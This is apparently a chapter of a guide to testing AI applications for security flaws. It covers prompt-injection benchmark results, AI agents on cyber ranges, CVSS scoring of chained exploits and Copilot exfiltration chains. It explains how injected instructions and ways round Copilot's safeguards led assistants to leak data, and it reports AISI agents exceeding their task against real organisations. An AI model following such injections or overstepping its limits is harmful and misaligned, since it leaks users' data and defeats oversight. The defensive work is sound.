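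The attacks exploit gaps in the user's request. In one example, the user asks the agent to update a note about a customer and email a summary to the account owner. According to a line in the note, summaries now go to another address, so the agent sends it there. Other attacks change the content of a message or make the agent include a malicious link in its answer.

Counting partial successes, the attack success rate across eight models ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-nano was the second most resistant, at 64%. Two other types of attack almost never worked because the user had set an explicit limit, such as "update ONLY the description". Testers could therefore compare how a model handles the same malicious content when the request is vague and when it is precise.

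Another 50 scenarios tested whether malicious text in one service could cause a change in another. The paper reports results for only one model on this set, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the attacks succeeded in 34 scenarios (68%). However, this conflicts with an appendix, which puts the number of scenarios at 49 and leaves the experiments to a later version.

The percentages probably overstate the danger of a typical attack. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly worked. They therefore treat the rates as upper bounds and emphasise the ranking of the models. Even the ranking may be unfair to Haiku, since they selected the scenarios based on its failures.

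The judging seems reasonably reliable. Haiku judged the attempts, and when GPT-5.4 rejudged 178 of them, the two models agreed in 92% of cases on whether any harm had occurred. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 usually found harm that Haiku had missed. Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using the random markers described earlier, because a marker in the attacker's mailbox needs no interpretation.

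Repeated attempts at an attack can be far from independent. In one experiment with 96 scenarios, a single piece of malicious content succeeded 55.2% of the time. If three attempts were independent and every scenario had that success rate, at least one would succeed in 91% of scenarios. Sending the same content three times succeeded in only 68.8%, probably because some scenarios were more vulnerable than others. For example, an attack that always works in half the scenarios and never works in the rest has an average success rate of 50%, however often the attacker repeats it.

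When the attacking model rewrote its content after each failure, the success rate within three attempts rose to 77.1%. The gain of 8.3 points over simple repetition has a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +21, so it could be due to chance. In a pilot with 15 retried scenarios, the model made substantial changes, such as a new cover story, in 60% of them, but Dingeto and Leeney don't claim that it invents new kinds of attack. A skilled person with several weeks could probably gain more from adapting than the model did.

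Three widely available filters caught almost none of 133 attacks from the benchmark, and a fourth caught 10% but flagged 14% of harmless content. Dingeto and Leeney's own filter caught 99%, but they had trained it on attacks from the same benchmark. A tester should therefore try the filter the application uses rather than assume it works on text from tools.

A company could copy the four stages for its own agent, but with simulated services this would only test how the agent handles malicious text. It wouldn't reveal a missing ownership check in the real order system or an excessive cloud permission.

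### What each kind of tester or tool finds

No single method covers every layer well:

| Method | Finds well | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Manual testers | Missing ownership checks, misuse of business rules, unexpected connections between flaws | Model failures that appear once in hundreds of attempts |
| Prompt scanners | Injections and leaks that known wordings trigger, and changes after a model update | Flaws that need no prompt, and wordings absent from their collection |
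| Conventional security tools | Outdated software, missing cookie flags, dangerous functions, broad cloud permissions | Whether a model's output can reach the flaw, and who should own a record |
| AI agents | New flaws in code and routes through several systems | Deliberate design choices and protections elsewhere, when they review source code |

Prompt scanners can miss variations on the attacks they test for. In an example from NVISO, a team launched a chatbot that was supposed to keep its system prompt secret. Their automated tests included known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user obtained the system prompt with a variation that the tests lacked. Scanners are still a good first step. In Quarkslab's case, a ready-made collection of prompts produced the odd answers, and people worked out how to use them.

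Conventional tools would have found the old copy of FFmpeg and the missing HttpOnly flag in the cases described earlier. They would probably have rated the missing flag as minor, because they don't account for a chatbot supplying the script. Their findings therefore belong in the joining table, even those rated low severity.

AI agents can also find flaws that aren't on any scanner's list. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an attack that ran code with the database server's privileges. If this happens during an assessment, the testers have to tell the maintainers as well as their client.

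AISI's test of its own cloud platform compared three ways of using models. In the simplest, which was also the easiest to start, a coding agent reviewed the source code. This produced the most reports of high or critical flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit, and some were choices AISI had made deliberately. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this approach took the most human time.

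In the other two approaches, an autonomous agent attacked the staging copy, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. Both approaches found the serious misconfiguration. One model found the five-step attack for less than £150 in usage fees, and the whole project's fees were less than £1,000, excluding staff time. AISI doesn't say how many false reports there were. Still, the result favours letting an agent test a running copy over giving it only the source code, at least for finding chained exploits.

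### AI agents on simulated networks

Until recently, AI agents were much better at single tasks than at long attacks. In an April 2025 contest described in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, but people did far better on the final multi-step challenges. Results from 2026 have since made this finding out of date.

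AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure long attacks. One range, The Last Ones, models a 32-step attack on a company, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the aim is to steal data from a protected internal database. The agent has to explore the network, steal credentials and move from one machine to another. It can process up to 100 million tokens per run.

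Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports. It succeeded in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Later models did better, and on 1 December 2026 AISI published results from the harder Zero Energy range:

| Model | Range | Completed attacks |
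|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the lower figure for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the higher one, along with the result for the newer Mythos version. Small differences between such counts mean little, because three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65% at 95% confidence, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos could therefore be closer in ability than these counts indicate, although the newer one also solved a second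 range that no model had completed before.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended network. Its builders planted the weaknesses, and the attack starts after the intruder has gained access. The range has no defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. By the summer of 2026, the best models could nearly complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so it no longer distinguishes well between them.

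According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger protection and no planted attack route. The models began without login credentials and had to take over the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test had limits beyond the faulty router. Help Net Security notes that no security team responded to the attack, that AISI had switched off a Windows protection for technical reasons, and that software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

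Neither range tests an AI application with a chatbot, retrieved documents and tools. The results show that an agent can chain weaknesses in conventional systems, so they apply mainly to the hosting part of a full-stack assessment. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. The public version of a model may refuse to attack anything, and testers should record this as a refusal by their tool, not as a success for the application's defences.

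An AI tester needs clear limits. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, with internet access deliberately enabled. DataCentreNews UK reports that some agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations, even when they had a valid way to complete the task. AISI found no evidence of real harm. In *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier says the agents exceeded their assignment but broke no explicit prohibition.

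The instructions should therefore list the systems the agent may attack and forbid everything else. They should also specify what the agent must do if it finds a password or an unexpected connection. Since the agent may ignore the instructions, network rules still have to contain it.

### The evidence to keep

For each attempt on a chain, the testers need a trace through every layer, because a screenshot of the chat would show only that the assistant gave a strange answer. For the support assistant, the trace would include the original email, the retrieved text, the full prompt, the model's unfiltered output, each tool call with its arguments, the permission decisions, the database queries and the outgoing message. A shared identifier and synchronised clocks let someone put these records in order later.

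Every trace should also include the versions of the application, model, system prompt, filters and settings, along with the latest comparison between staging and production. Otherwise, if the attack stops working a month later, nobody can tell whether a fix worked or the provider changed the model.

The testers should keep their failed attempts as well, because a success rate needs both numbers. They should sort the failures by cause:

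- the malicious text never reached the model;
- the model read the text but didn't follow it;
- the model followed it but a control blocked the result;
- the test itself broke down.

Only failures in the middle two groups are evidence of resistance. In AgentRedBench, the attacking model failed to produce usable content for 14 of Sonnet's scenarios. Counting these as successful defences made Sonnet look safer than it was by an estimated one or two percentage points.

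Complete traces of the agent's actions also let testers have old attempts judged again without repeating them, as Dingeto and Leeney did with GPT-5.4. The traces may contain working credentials and details of unrepaired flaws, so the testers should encrypt them, restrict access and agree on a date for deleting them.

Finally, the testers should compare their timeline with the alerts from the company's monitoring. AISI's staging copy had the same detection systems as production. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected traffic. For each step of a chain, the testers should record whether an alert appeared, how long it took and whether anyone responded. If the assistant sends a customer's order record to a stranger at 10:02 and the alert arrives at 10:20,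 monitoring has detected the theft too late to prevent it.

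## Scoring a chain, choosing the fix and retesting

Testers usually deliver a list of flaws sorted by severity, and the company fixes them from the top down. This order can be badly wrong when flaws are chained, because a severity score measures what one flaw does by itself.

The CVSS scoring standard is designed to work this way. The *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1, published by FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the standard, tells analysts to count only an outcome they are confident the attacker can reach. In its example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends a simple request. The flaw scores 7.5, for lost confidentiality alone, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. If someone already logged in to the machine obtains the same password, the analyst can assume they will use it, so the score covers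 full control.

That caution makes sense for an analyst who scores a software product without knowing where customers will install it. Testers of a complete application know where it is installed and can often try the password.

### The Quarkslab links, scored

The chain in Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* shows how large the gap can be. Quarkslab published no scores, so the scores below are based on its description and use version 3.1. Another analyst might choose some ratings differently.

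| Finding | What the attacker gains from it alone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on prompts | Can run up costs and perhaps slow the service | 4.3 |
| Answers can contain scripts | A script in the attacker's own session | 0.0 |
| Cookie without HttpOnly | Nothing until a script runs in someone's page | 0.0 |
| No adequate content security policy | Nothing until an answer contains something harmful | 0.0 |
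| No ownership check on conversations | Other people's conversations | 6.5 |
| The whole chain | An administrator's session, after one click | 8.0 or 9.0 |

The zeros follow from FIRST's rule that analysts should count only the access a flaw adds. Many testers would give the script 5.4, the usual score for cross-site scripting, but that score is for a script that another user will see. In this application, another user can see the script only because the ownership check is missing, so the 5.4 already includes part of the chain.

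A company that repairs everything rated 7.0 or higher would repair none of these links. Merchants who process credit cards face a stricter threshold. According to FIRST's 2019 guide, they must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Three of the five links would still pass. Similarly, the security company cirosec (2026) notes that reviewers usually rate a missing or loose content security policy as uncritical, but that it becomes dangerous when combined with risks specific to AI.

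### What the CVSS guides say about chains

CVSS rates individual vulnerabilities, and neither version has a formal metric for chains. The guides for both versions advise analysts to list each vulnerability with its score and add a score for the chain. If one flaw becomes exploitable only after another has been exploited, the analyst may combine the least restrictive exploitability ratings with the most serious impact ratings.

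In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code if a user cooperates, but the code can do little harm. The other gives full control to someone who already has a local account. The flaws score 6.3 and 7.8 under the CVSS 3.1 formula. The chain scores 8.8 because it is as easy to start as the remote flaw and as harmful as the local one.

Applying this rule mechanically to Quarkslab's chain gives the wrong score. The least restrictive link is the missing ownership check, which needs no click, but the full chain needs one. The most serious impact in the table is the disclosure of conversations, which would leave the chain at 6.5 or less. None of the links gives full control on its own, because that comes from what an administrator's session permits. The analyst therefore has to rate the whole path, based on what it requires of an attacker who starts with an ordinary account and the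 impact the testers actually achieved, which gives a score of 8.0.

The 9.0 comes from a metric called scope, which records whether an attack crosses into something under a different security authority. FIRST counts cross-site scripting as a crossing, because the flaw is in the web application and the script runs in the user's browser. But the main damage in this chain is to the platform. The guide's own chain has no change of scope, so it doesn't settle how to rate this one. Counting a change of scope raises the finding from "high" to "critical", so reports should print the individual ratings next to the score. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) avoids this problem by having analysts separately rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to any subsequent systems, such as browsers.

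For version 4.0 of the score, experts compared 270 groups of vulnerabilities, and a method for ranking chess players turned their choices into an order. A higher score predicts that experts would more often call a flaw severe. No version of the score is a probability. The testers' success rates are the best evidence of how likely the attack is to work in this application.

### Separate findings that refer to each other

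The report should list the chain as its own finding, because nobody will see from the links alone that together they allow a takeover. Each link also needs a separate finding, or the developers will repair whichever is easiest, close the ticket and forget the others.

Each link therefore gets its own number, score, owner and repair, and a list of the chains it belongs to. The chain's entry lists the starting position, the harm, the links in order, the measured success rates and any condition, such as a click. If a link appears in several chains, repairing it is more valuable than its score alone indicates.

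At least one repair that breaks the chain should be due by the chain's deadline, and the other links can keep their later deadlines. Once a retest confirms that the chain is broken, the company can close the chain's entry. The entries for the other links stay open until someone repairs those links or accepts the risk in writing.

The guides also let an analyst name types of flaws that would complete a chain, even if nobody has found such a flaw yet. An analyst reporting on LangGraph could have written that its unsafe checkpoint loading becomes critical once an attacker can alter what the database returns.

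### A repair example

A company can use severity to judge how urgent a chain is, but not to choose which link to repair. A small calculation with invented figures can help with that choice.

Suppose an application has the same kind of flaws as Quarkslab's. An attacker with an ordinary account can send 500 prompts before anyone notices, and each has a 2% chance of producing an answer with a working script. The attacker then sends the conversation's address to one colleague, who has a 10% chance of opening it. The colleague has no right to see the conversation, but the server doesn't check. Once the page opens, the script always works. The chance of a successful attack is

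P = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × a × v

where p is the injection rate, n the number of attempts and v the chance that the victim opens the link. The factor a is 1 if the ownership check is missing and 0 if it works.

| Change | Chance of getting a working script | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| Injection rate cut tenfold, to 0.2% | 63% | 6.3% |
| Injection rate cut a hundredfold, to 0.02% | 9.5% | 1% |
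| Limit of 20 attempts, injection rate still 2% | 33% | 3.3% |
| Limit of 20 attempts and injection rate of 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Training halves the chance of a click | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| Ownership check restored | Any | 0% on this path |

A tenfold improvement in the model removes only slightly more than a third of the risk here, because 500 attempts are far more than the attacker needs. A crude limit on prompts reduces the risk more, provided the attacker can't register more accounts.

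The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, although real attempts often fail for a shared reason. It also assumes that the attacker sees which attempt worked, which is realistic because the answer appears in the attacker's own chat. Finally, it assumes a single victim. If the attacker sends the address to ten colleagues who decide independently, the chance that at least one opens it is 65%, and the whole attack still has a 41% chance of success even after the tenfold improvement.

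The zero in the last row is the most fragile figure because it holds only if the check covers every function that returns a conversation, including any search or export. It also excludes paths that don't involve opening a conversation without permission.

### Where to repair

Counting the theft of conversations by simply requesting them, the example has four paths:

- a colleague opens the attacker's link;
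- an administrator reviews the attacker's conversation;
- the attacker requests other people's conversations directly;
- a victim pastes in a prompt and an image carries data out.

The table compares repairs at four points. Its ratings are judgements based on the disclosed cases, because nobody has measured these repairs against each other.

| Repair | Reliability | Cost | Lost function | Effect on the four paths |
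|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: training, instructions, injection filters | Low against an attacker who adapts | Small at first, but it recurs with new attacks and models | Some refused harmless requests | Closes none, makes three harder |
| Output handling: neutralise scripts before display | High if it happens every time the page displays text | Small, one repair for each place that shows answers | Some formatting | Closes two, or three if it also removes outside images |
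| Permissions: check who owns each conversation | High, because code can decide the question | Medium, because every function needs the check | Almost none | Closes two |
| Network exit: restrict where browser and server can send data | High for blocked destinations, poor if an allowed one forwards data | Medium, because someone must examine each destination | Outside images and web pages | Closes the image path and stops scripts from sending data straight out |

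Blocking the route that carries data out of the application doesn't stop a script that is already running. The script can still change records in the victim's name or copy stolen text into a conversation that the attacker can open.

Output handling and the ownership check make a good pair because, if outside images are also removed, they close all four paths. Both take little work for the protection they give, and they belong to different layers, so one mistake is unlikely to defeat both. The company should also set the HttpOnly flag, which takes minutes, though it protects only the token.

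Choosing a fix is harder for an assistant that reads email. Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious input and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. A company that wants its assistant to read strangers' emails and search its files has to concentrate on blocking the ways data can leave, and there can be many. It can also limit the private data the assistant can reach. Ownership checks do this with almost no loss of usefulness, but an assistant without access to the mailbox can't answer questions about email. The trifecta covers only theft. An injection can make an agent delete records without sending any data out, so dangerous actions need their own permission checks.

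As explained earlier, model repairs matter most where code can't decide and where the attacker gets few attempts. Elsewhere they are a supplement.

### Five chains in Copilot

Disclosures about Microsoft's Copilot products are the best public record of what happens after a company fixes a chained exploit. There were five between June 2025 and December 2026, including EchoLeak and SearchLeak, described earlier.

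Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. The victim clicked a Microsoft link containing a prompt, which Copilot ran in the victim's session. The prompt was an instruction to put private information into a web address and fetch that address. Underhill (2026) reported the attack on 14 January in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, and Varonis has since updated its post.

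Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually required a good reason to fetch an address, so the researchers presented the task as a puzzle about identifying a bird. It could also remove sensitive data from the address, but only in the first request. When the prompt instructed Copilot to make every call twice and compare the results, only the second request contained the secret test phrase.

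The attacker's server could respond to each request with a new instruction, asking first for the user's name, then the location, then a summary of the last conversation. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab, and the original link revealed little about what the attacker would take. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) states that the attack did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but SearchLeak used the same kind of link against those customers in June.

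Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) returned to the consumer version of Copilot. The researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and used its refusals to ask further questions. In its answers, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting in the web address that let a link do this. With this setting, one click made Copilot search the victim's connected services, such as Gmail, put the result into a web address and fetch that address. Varonis lists a third flaw, which lets a web page that the user asks Copilot to summarise write lasting instructions into its memory. The theft works without this flaw, so the flaw is better understood as a second attack path than as a third link in the chain.

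CoSnitch was published after Reprompt, but Varonis reported it in December 2025, before Reprompt became public, so it can't be evidence that attackers found a way around the Reprompt repair. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, which means a second chain with the same start and exit as Reprompt stayed open for about eight months after it was reported. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft hasn't explained its repair, so outsiders can't tell which link it removed.

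The latest disclosure, ReLeak, is stronger evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers the work, published on 3 December 2026 by the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks. As in EchoLeak, the instructions arrived in an email, and Copilot's injection defences failed to stop them. The team found three independent ways to get data out. The first used an image fetched through Bing. The second used documents that Copilot created, whose web addresses Microsoft's background systems then visited. The third used Copilot's sandbox for running code, which was supposed to have no outside connection.

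| Chain | Product | Disclosed | How instructions arrived | How data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Email | Image fetched through Teams |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | January 2026 | Link | Address fetched by Copilot |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | June 2026 | Link | Image fetched through Bing |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | August 2026 | Link | Address fetched by Copilot |
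| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | December 2026 | Email | Image fetched through Bing, generated documents, or the code sandbox |

SearchLeak combined Reprompt's entrance with an exit much like EchoLeak's. ReLeak combined EchoLeak's entrance with SearchLeak's exit, five months after Microsoft had recorded SearchLeak as fully fixed. The public accounts don't specify whether SearchLeak and ReLeak used the same Bing function.

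These are different products, and a repair in one may never have reached the code of another. Security companies publish the attacks that worked, so the table can't show how many attacks Microsoft's repairs prevented. It does show that the weakness at the start, a model that follows instructions from the wrong source, remained after each repair further down the chain. Infosecurity Magazine lists a separate CVE number for each of ReLeak's exits and none for that shared weakness. A company that tracks its repairs by CVE number could mark all three as done while the shared weakness remains.

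### The LiteLLM patches

The same problem occurred within one program in the LiteLLM case, and the source code shows why. STAR Labs found some of the links it used to rebuild its broken chains by studying the patches. The researchers were checking the repair for an earlier template flaw when they found the flaw that let users smuggle extra permissions into a key. After a later repair, they started by reading the changed code. A patch shows an attacker which check was missing, so the attacker can look for other places that lack the same check.

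In LiteLLM, the fix often belonged "in the function next to it", as with the references to secrets that exposed the master key. STAR Labs argues that LiteLLM should have checked these references when saving a setting, because too many parts of the code later fill in the secret.

A fix also has to reach the version people run. The build at the hacking contest lacked the last fix. It did contain another change, which made the original method of running code require a browser login. But the team could still steal the master key, so they used it to log in and get the cookie they needed.

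The versions that STAR Labs attacked from 19 April to 8 May appeared four to nine days apart. A retest that took two weeks to arrange would have covered software already out of date.

### Rules for a retest

These cases suggest a retest with five parts.

The testers first replay the original chain against the unrepaired copy, to confirm that it still works, and then against the repaired one. The trace should show that the chain fails at the repaired link. If it fails earlier, perhaps because the model happened to refuse, the repair hasn't been tested. If the repair is a check in ordinary code, one run with a hostile stand-in for the model is normally enough. A repair at the model needs many more runs. For example, to support a claim that it cut the injection rate from 2% to below 0.2%, the testers need about 1,500 attempts without a success.

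Testers should also try variants of the original attack. They can ask for the forbidden action twice, as in Reprompt, use another notation for the same image, or call a neighbouring function that changes the same record. They should read the patch, as an attacker would. Some variants make outgoing data look harmless. In the ZombieAgent attack, described by The Hacker News, the attacker gave ChatGPT a list of prebuilt addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT sent out the data by opening the matching address for each character in turn. A filter that looks for secrets inside an address would miss this, because each address stands for only one character.

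**The testers check every remaining link from an assumed-breach start**, acting as if the repaired link had failed again. In the earlier example, they would open the attacker's conversation in a colleague's browser despite the restored check and see whether the script still runs. If it does, the application depends on a single repair, and the testers should report that.

The company must confirm that the live version contains the repair, then replace any keys and end any sessions that an attacker could have stolen. Instructions planted in an assistant's memory need particular attention because repairing the flaw that let them in doesn't remove them. According to Varonis, they also survive a password change and stay until the user deletes them.

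Testers should measure the injection rate again whenever the model, a filter, the system prompt or a tool description changes. When a tool is added, they should review the table of what each weakness needs and provides, since the new tool may supply something that an old finding lacked. After a change in permissions, they should list again what the affected account can reach and rerun every chain that uses that account. Outside services change without notice, so the company should also recheck its allowed destinations on a fixed date.

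Most of this work takes little effort once the first assessment has produced saved prompts, a stand-in and a staging copy. Developers can run the tests of ordinary code with every release. Searching for new variants takes people and time, so it makes sense to reserve it for larger changes.

### Judging an assessment report

Someone who commissions an assessment may not be able to repeat any of the tests, but can still check the report. A good one answers these questions:

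- Where does the attacker start in each chain, and what harm do they reach?
- Did the testers run the whole path, or did they join some links on paper?
- Which links did they take as granted?
- How many attempts did they make, and how many succeeded?
- Which versions did they test, and how did the test copy differ from the live system?
- Does every link have its own finding, owner and repair?
- Which paths did nobody test, and why?
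- After a repair, which check stopped the attack, and which links are still open?

Other features suggest that a supplier has sold a model-only test as a full-stack assessment:

- All the evidence consists of prompts and answers, or screenshots of a chat.
- The main result is a single percentage of blocked attacks.
- The testers had one user account or only a key for the model, so they couldn't have checked whether one user can read another's records.
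- The report never mentions cookies, content security policies, service accounts or network rules.
- "Infrastructure" appears in the scope, but the results name no server, database or cloud account.
- Every recommendation concerns the system prompt or a filter.

If the application is sound, testers may find little to report in the layers below the model. The report should then list the checks that held, with the requests the testers sent and the replies they received.
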